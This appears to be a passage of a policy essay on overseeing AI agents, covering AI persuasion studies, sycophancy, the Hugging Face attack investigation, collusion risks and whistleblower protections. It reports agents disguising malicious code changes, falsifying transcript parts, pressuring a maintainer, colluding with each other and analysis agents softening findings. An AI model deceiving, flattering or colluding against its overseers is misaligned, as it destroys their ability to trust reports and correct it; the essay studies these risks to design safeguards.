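Only deliberate persuasion requires intent, in the limited sense that the system produces arguments because of their effect on the overseer's verdict. A system can also mislead her by accident. An agent that has misread a refund request will often report that it paid the right amount, because the same misreading shapes its report. Depending on the system or gaining from it can also influence her, even if the system doesn't intend it.

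Tests have to measure intent and effect separately. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) does this in nine experiments with 10,101 people, counting how often a model uses manipulative tactics and measuring how much people's beliefs or behaviour change. A company that only searched its transcripts for manipulative language would miss an honest-sounding mistake that misled people.

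### How persuasive AI systems are

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 online participants. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

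| Persuader | Shift in agreement, compared with a neutral chat |
|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a neutral chat, talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, and talking to a professional canvasser raised it by 6.6 pence.

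The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can deliver. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but about 12 when the researchers limited it to the length and speed of human messages. Under those limits, it did no better than the coached debaters. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones, and participants could barely tell when their partner was making things up.

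These results don't show that an AI system could talk a trained reviewer out of a finding. The participants gave opinions on policy, which have no right answer, and they lost nothing by changing their minds. A reviewer has a transcript to check and may lose a bonus if she is wrong. The researchers had also instructed the AI to persuade, so the study provides little evidence of how often a system would try without being told. Knowing more about the issue may offer some protection, but probably not much. The AI's lead over human persuaders was 5.4 points among people who knew more and 7.0 among those who knew less.

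The AI's effect on participants' opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 when the researchers contacted them again, typically ten months later. This does little to protect transcript review, because a reviewer who believes a bad explanation for only five minutes can approve the transcript in that time.

AI systems sometimes try to persuade people who guard against bad code. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, an agent pressured the maintainer of a real software project, who refused. Levy, Yang and Pelrine (2026) write in *AI Persuasion as a Threat to Human Control* that nobody has yet studied this threat systematically. They asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios in which an AI persuades someone at a leading developer to weaken its safeguards. The researchers disagreed so much that almost every scenario was ranked first by one of them and last by another.

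A desk could collect some of the missing evidence itself by choosing at random, for each seeded failure, whether the reviewer sees the agent's explanation or only the record of its actions. With 40 seeded failures a week, it would need roughly 15 weeks to detect a fall in the catch rate from 80% to 70%.

### The Hugging Face investigation

The three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face had six days at OpenAI. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the attacking agents had sent one another. If the transcripts averaged two million tokens, one person reading full time would need about 65 years to read them. AI agents did much of the analysis, and the researchers considered them significantly worse than human researchers in judgement and reliability, according to METR's *Brief independent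 investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

The analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to follow and did not always highlight the most important findings. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist. The researchers checked what they could by hand, but often had to trust what the agents reported.

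Some of the errors favoured the agents under investigation. The analysis agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, and they often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent had given a malicious code change a harmless description, and the analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analysis agent then suggested that the first had been too harsh, partly because other agents had approved the change.

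A human evaluator who wrote those summaries would look captured. METR found no specific evidence that either analysis agent had understated the deception on purpose, but it could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied elsewhere in its analysis. The principal gets a softened finding whether or not the agent intended to soften it.

The researchers also depended on OpenAI for their tools, using about $400,000 worth of free access to its models. METR says that without AI, a similar investigation would have been infeasible in the time available.

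### When AI help improves a review

Other evidence suggests that AI can make overseers better at their work. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026), 71 people tried to provoke failures in generative AI. Their average success rate was 4.0% on their own and 14.2% with help from AI agents. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) studied people reviewing court cases in which the defendant had not responded. Reviewers with an AI assistant followed some of its wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes. Its correct recommendations helped them avoid errors that unassisted reviewers made.

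An AI's help can make people more or less accurate, depending on what it shows them. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, people checked factual statements on which an AI was unsure. Those who saw only the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected were right 73.3% of the time, compared with 69.3% for people without help. When people also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict, they were less accurate than unassisted people on statements the AI got wrong. Showing only the search results and quotations did not have this effect.

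The evidence stopped helping as people became more practised, and seeing the AI's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them perform worse. A review desk could therefore have its AI assistant point to relevant steps in a transcript without saying whether they are failures, and test every few months whether this still helps reviewers catch more failures.

AI assistants can check less carefully when they expect few errors, much as people do, which is another reason to test them with seeded failures. *Counting the Bandages* gave AI reviewers drafts, 30% of which contained an error, but told some reviewers that the rate was 3%. Those reviewers looked up about seven fewer figures on average. At an error rate of 2%, three in four reviewers checked nothing.

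### Flattery and attachment

AI models tend to agree with the people who use them. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In an experiment from the paper's preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an AI. Those who got a flattering version became more convinced that they had been in the right, trusted the AI more and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality.

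An AI system can influence its overseer without intending to. If developers train models on users' ratings, and users rate flattery highly, training will favour flattery. Similarly, a company that picks the review assistant its reviewers like best may get the one that most often tells them their first impression was right. The company can avoid this by choosing the assistant that catches the most seeded failures, or by having reviewers ask for the assistant's analysis before telling it what they think.

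The experiments were about personal conflicts, so they don't show how much flattery affects technical reviews. A reviewer who writes "this looks fine to me, do you agree?" is asking for the same kind of reassurance, but nobody seems to have measured how many failures reviewers miss because of it.

People can also become attached to a particular model. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, and users protested so strongly that OpenAI restored the old model within days. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed a personal bond with the model, and about 13% described relying on it for work or other practical tasks. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's hashtag, so they can't show how common such feelings are among users.

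*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. An overseer attached to a model in this way might hesitate to recommend that its developer withdraw it. This is speculation, since the people who protested were customers and had no duty to look for failures. But a team could ask overseers about such attachments, just as it asks about friendships with the developer's staff.

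### When trusting the system pays

A reviewer can gain from trusting an AI system even if it has done nothing to win her trust. Suppose each agent at the desk ends its transcript with a short account of what it did. The account takes three minutes to read and the whole transcript takes twelve, so a reviewer who reads only the accounts meets her quota of 200 in ten hours instead of 40. If the accounts reveal 40% of serious failures, she catches at most that share, half as many as a reviewer who reads the whole transcripts attentively. Seeds will reveal that she is skipping the transcripts only if some of them come with an account that describes a successful run.

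Presenting an agent's work more clearly may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people checking an agent's record of its steps missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy. A manager who judged the display by reviewers' speed or opinions would probably adopt it anyway.

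An overseer can also gain from the system's release. By Tirole's condition, a $2,000 launch bonus tempts her to stay silent as much as a $2,000 bribe would. Her employer pays the bonus and can stop paying it, but favours from a developer to an outside evaluator are much harder to see and prevent.

Someone who relies on a model for her daily work has a similar stake in keeping it, even though that stake isn't part of any bonus scheme. One of the protesters in Lai's study called the sudden loss of GPT-4o "a huge blow to business". An evaluation team could keep a second model ready for its own work, so that a finding against the first would disrupt that work less.

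### Whether an AI system could strike a bargain

Real collusion would require the system's favours to depend on the overseer's silence. A system without money could still offer to save her time, for example by drafting her report. But she would have to believe that this help would stop if she reported a failure, which is unlikely because most assistants help whoever asks.

The system would also have to keep its side of the deal. A system with no memory between sessions cannot recognise a reviewer who did it a favour last week, and the developer may replace a system before it can return the favour. In Abbink's bribery experiment, corrupt decisions were much less common when partners changed every round. But training can have some of the same effect as memory. If a developer trains its agents on reviewers' approvals, later versions will produce more of whatever won approval, including misleading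 accounts, even if no one made a deal.

Collusion is a more realistic worry when the overseer is an AI system. During the Hugging Face incident, some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. They did this without payment, so a model of collusion based on bribes would not have predicted it. METR worried that reading transcripts of the incident might make its analysis agents more likely to side with the agents they were examining, though it saw no clear case of this.

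There seems to be no published case of a human overseer staying silent in return for favours from an AI system. There is stronger evidence for the risks of persuasion, dependence and badly designed rewards, and a company can reduce all three without determining what the system intends.

### Safeguards that still work

Fines and bans don't deter an AI system from misbehaving, except perhaps through training. Other measures against collusion apply better to AI systems, but their effect on trained reviewers facing a persuasive AI is largely untested.

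The desk can log everything that passes between a reviewer and an AI system, so that a colleague can read the conversation behind a surprising approval. The system must not be able to edit the log. METR estimated that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it examined, though all the cases it found were minor and easy to spot. The system should also have no private channel to reviewers, such as email, because the log would miss anything said there.

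Limiting the length of the system's explanations might also help. In the experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, restricting the AI to human length and speed reduced its effect from about 14 points to about 10. The reviewer would still need the full transcript, since a short explanation can leave out the step that went wrong.

If the overseer's AI assistant comes from a different developer than the system being overseen, the two are less likely to share blind spots or favour each other. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a project that uses OpenAI's models to review research papers, had one of Anthropic's models audit those models' decisions. The two agreed on 90% of decisions at the first screening and 83% at the full review, but as with human reviewers, agreement doesn't show that the decisions were correct. A developer may also refuse to let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts.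 An evaluator could then run a model with publicly available weights on the developer's own computers, if a good enough one exists.

Paired decisions work best if only one reviewer sees the system's explanation, as with AI summaries. An argument that fools one person often fools another, but a second reviewer who works only from the record of the agent's actions cannot be misled by it. Reading the whole record takes time, so a desk could reserve this arrangement for release decisions and its riskiest transcripts.

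## Protecting overseers who report failures

An overseer who sees through an AI system's explanation and finds a real failure still has to decide whether to report it. Most reports will do her no harm, but she could lose her job, her shares and the goodwill of her colleagues over one that delays a launch or embarrasses an executive. A dismissal may also make it harder for her to find another job, because a company that guards secrets will hesitate to hire someone whose last employer accused her of mishandling them.

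### The price of one report

Suppose a reviewer at the desk earns $80,000 a year and finds a failure that would delay a launch. If the company dismissed her for reporting it, she would lose about $100,000: $40,000 in wages during six months without work, $30,000 in shares, and $30,000 because her next job would pay less. She will report the failure if:

b + m ≥ p × L

Here b is her bonus, m is the value she places on seeing the failure fixed, p is how much reporting raises her chance of dismissal, and L is what she would lose if dismissed. The $800 bonus for a proven catch is enough on its own only if p is at most 0.8%. If p is 2%, reporting costs her $2,000 on average. She will still report if fixing the failure is worth at least $1,200 to her, as it would be to many people who choose this work.

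Raising the bonus to $2,000 would cost the company an extra $9,600 a week, because it would have to pay the higher bonus for all eight failures the desk catches each week, most of which are safe to report. Promising a year's salary to anyone it dismisses after such a report would be cheaper. The promise would reduce her possible loss to $20,000 and the average cost of reporting to $400, and the company would pay only if it dismissed someone.

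Employees of leading AI developers can have far more at stake. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that in 2024 the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Even a 2% chance of losing $2 million is an expected loss of $40,000, or 50 times the desk's bonus.

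### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

In autumn 2026, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or alignment. In a 1 October statement quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, OpenAI said its investigation had found that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". A week later, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI replied that it had found "a significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that the dismissals were not about raising safety concerns. In the full reply, reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), OpenAI doesn't identify the information or explain what the three did with it.

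*The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal report that appears in Hindustan Times, gives the most detailed account. OpenAI suspected the three researchers of leaking details of its models' internal designs to an outside safety researcher. Its security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages on Signal to talk to Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, had worked on METR's Hugging Face investigation. OpenAI says it had not approved Signal for such conversations, but that using it was not the only reason for the dismissals.

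The three say they never shared confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI. Greenblatt denies giving any to reporters. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the investigation, so talking to METR was his job. He says OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but did not say what he had done wrong or put anything in writing. Balesni says that he had permission to talk to Greenblatt about a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

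Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, then opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

These accounts are partly compatible, since someone with permission to talk to an evaluator can still tell him too much. OpenAI may have good legal and ethical reasons not to publish its evidence, as Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. But without that evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether the researchers broke an important rule or OpenAI used a minor breach to remove critics. All three had publicly voiced concern about AI safety, which makes retaliation possible but doesn't prove it.

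Leopold Aschenbrenner's earlier dismissal from OpenAI, in 2024, raised similar questions. He says the main official reason was a document he had shared with outside researchers. According to *OpenAI #8: The Right to Warn*, he also says the company told him it would have warned him rather than dismissed him if he had not written a memo about its security. This is his account, but he at least says he knew which document had caused the trouble.

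Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to outside organisations and to raise safety concerns. He has an interest in the dispute, and nobody has published a survey of OpenAI's staff. Still, the fear would make sense even if OpenAI had good grounds for the dismissals, because colleagues who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell which of their own conversations are safe. If the news raises an employee's estimate of her chance of being dismissed for talking to an evaluator from 0.5% to 2%, her expected loss from talking quadruples. In their letter, the researchers asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would reduce this uncertainty whatever the truth about the dismissals.

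The researchers also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissals as an excuse to end its work with outside evaluators, but the company later signed its November agreements.

Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives wrote to OpenAI on 29 October to ask what the three had shared and with whom, and gave it until 13 November to answer. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026), their letter also described a warning that two employees gave executives months before the attack on Hugging Face, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. Protecting people who report failures is therefore not enough if the person who receives the report has a reason to ignore it.

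### Legal protection in California, the EU and Washington

Laws differ in who they protect and whom those people may tell.

| Law | Who can use it | What they may report | To whom | Outside evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate | Not covered |
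| EU Whistleblower Directive, which has covered the AI Act since August 2026 | Current and former employees, job applicants, contractors and contractors' staff | Breaches of the AI Act | An internal channel or a public authority, and the public in limited cases | Probably covered if they work under a contract |
| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill | Current and former employees and independent contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, and failures to respond to specific dangers | Managers, regulators, law enforcement or Congress | Possibly covered if they count as contractors |

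SB 53 applies to companies that train the models requiring the most computing power, so it doesn't help the readers at the review desk, whose employer only runs AI agents. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

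Korbak and Balesni probably did the kind of work that SB 53 covers. The Act might protect what they told their managers about catastrophic risks, but not what anyone told METR or Redwood, because it does not list outside evaluators as recipients of protected reports. An employee who sues must show that a protected report contributed to her dismissal. The company must then prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. Putting this burden on the company helps because an outsider has almost no way to establish the real reason for a disputed dismissal. In January 2026, for example, OpenAI dismissed a safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. Sayidali and colleagues report that the company accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies.

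The EU directive covers more people, and a contract cannot waive its protections. If an employer punishes someone after a report, the employer has to prove it had another reason. But the directive only protects reports of breaches of the law, and a model can be dangerous without its developer breaking any rule. It is also unclear how much the directive would help an American employee in San Francisco, or an evaluator like METR that works without payment.

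The American bill would protect people who warn of a "substantial and specific" danger even if nobody has broken the law. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who foresaw the escape that led to the Hugging Face attack and warned the government. It is unclear whether she would have any protection under current law, because most state laws, though not New York's, cover only reports of illegal conduct.

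Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Congress was still negotiating that bill on 1 December. A new Congress meets in January, and sponsors would have to reintroduce anything this one has not passed.

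### Whether rewards bring out more reports

Legal protection makes reporting less risky, and a reward gives people a reason to accept the risk that remains. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Among the cases detected by someone outside management, employees exposed 17%, auditors 10% and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, 7%. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person was fired, resigned under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. These were large public scandals, so the figure is weak evidence of how employees are treated when a manager quietly fixes the problem they report.

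Employees uncovered 41% of the frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries, probably because of financial rewards. The American government pays for a great deal of health care, and under the False Claims Act, people who expose fraud against the government can sue on its behalf and keep 15–30% of what it recovers. Health-care fraud may also be easier for employees to see, so rewards may not explain the whole gap.

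The SEC has run its own reward programme since 2011. It pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects when these exceed $1 million. In its 2024 financial year it awarded about $255 million to 47 people and received nearly 25,000 tips, but more than 14,000 of these came from just two people. That supports the objection that rewards attract weak claims, which take up staff time even if they earn nothing. But two prolific senders are easy to filter out, and a large number of poor tips doesn't show that the programme finds fewer frauds. In a 2021 study of the False Claims Act, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that stronger financial incentives led to more lawsuits and increased the share that ended in a settlement. If the extra lawsuits had mostly been weak, that share should have fallen.

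People who report AI safety failures would rarely earn such rewards today. The SEC pays for reports of securities violations, so an AI employee would need evidence that, for example, her company had misled investors. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill offers a reward. Even if California paid reporters 30% of a fine, they could earn at most $300,000 per violation, because SB 53 limits each fine to $1 million. That would not make up for losing $2 million in shares. For now, an overseer's contract probably matters more than any reward.

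### Contract terms and how they fail

Most American employers can dismiss someone without giving a reason, unless her contract says otherwise. An overseer's contract could require three months' notice, written reasons and approval from outside the team she watches, such as from a board committee. At the review desk's company, the head of engineering could complain about a reviewer but not dismiss her. These protections fail if the committee accepts the executives' account without checking it, or if the company transfers the overseer instead of dismissing her. The contract should therefore also cover transfers and decisions not to renew it within a year of a report. A company that suspects a leak must still be able to act quickly, so it could suspend her access but keep her on full pay while the committee examines the evidence.

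Her contract could also guarantee a year's pay and let her keep the shares she has earned. Such guarantees often exclude dismissal for misconduct, so if the company alone decides what counts as misconduct, it can avoid paying by accusing her of breaching confidentiality. An independent person should decide instead, and she should be free to publish the decision. The contract should also let her sell her shares on the same terms as current staff, because shares in a private company are of little use to her if she can't sell them.

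An overseer who finds a failure needs a way to reach the board or a regulator without going through her managers. SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to brief directors on the reports every quarter. But if only one person has studied a faulty safeguard, even an anonymous report about it will identify her. The board may also pass her report back to the executives it criticises. A deadline for a written answer, and a right to go to the regulator if none arrives, would make her report harder to ignore.

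Written rules should tell employees what they may share with evaluators. A short list of forbidden topics, with everything else allowed, is easier to follow than a requirement to ask permission each time. Anthropic's rules for METR take roughly this form, and the forbidden topics include model architectures. But even a short list can block a safety disclosure. The three OpenAI researchers were worried about new architectures that would hide a model's reasoning, and such an architecture is both a trade secret and a safety concern. For topics like this, the rules should name someone who can approve a disclosure within a few days.

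The company should also provide a messaging system that keeps a record, because an employee wrongly suspected of a leak can't clear herself with messages that have disappeared. But if managers can read everything, employees may stop speaking frankly to evaluators. A board committee could hold the record and open it only to investigate a specific allegation.

Finally, her contract should not stop her from criticising the company during or after her employment. OpenAI used to make departing employees sign lifelong non-disparagement agreements that they could not disclose, according to *OpenAI: Exodus*. The contract should also promise severance pay without any new conditions, so that the company cannot demand such an agreement in return for it on her last day. A broad confidentiality clause can also silence her, so it needs an exception for reports to the board, regulators and authorised evaluators.

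Outside evaluators need similar terms in their agreements with developers, especially in California, where SB 53 doesn't protect them. The agreements could require a developer that wants to remove one member of an evaluation team to give the principal its reasons.
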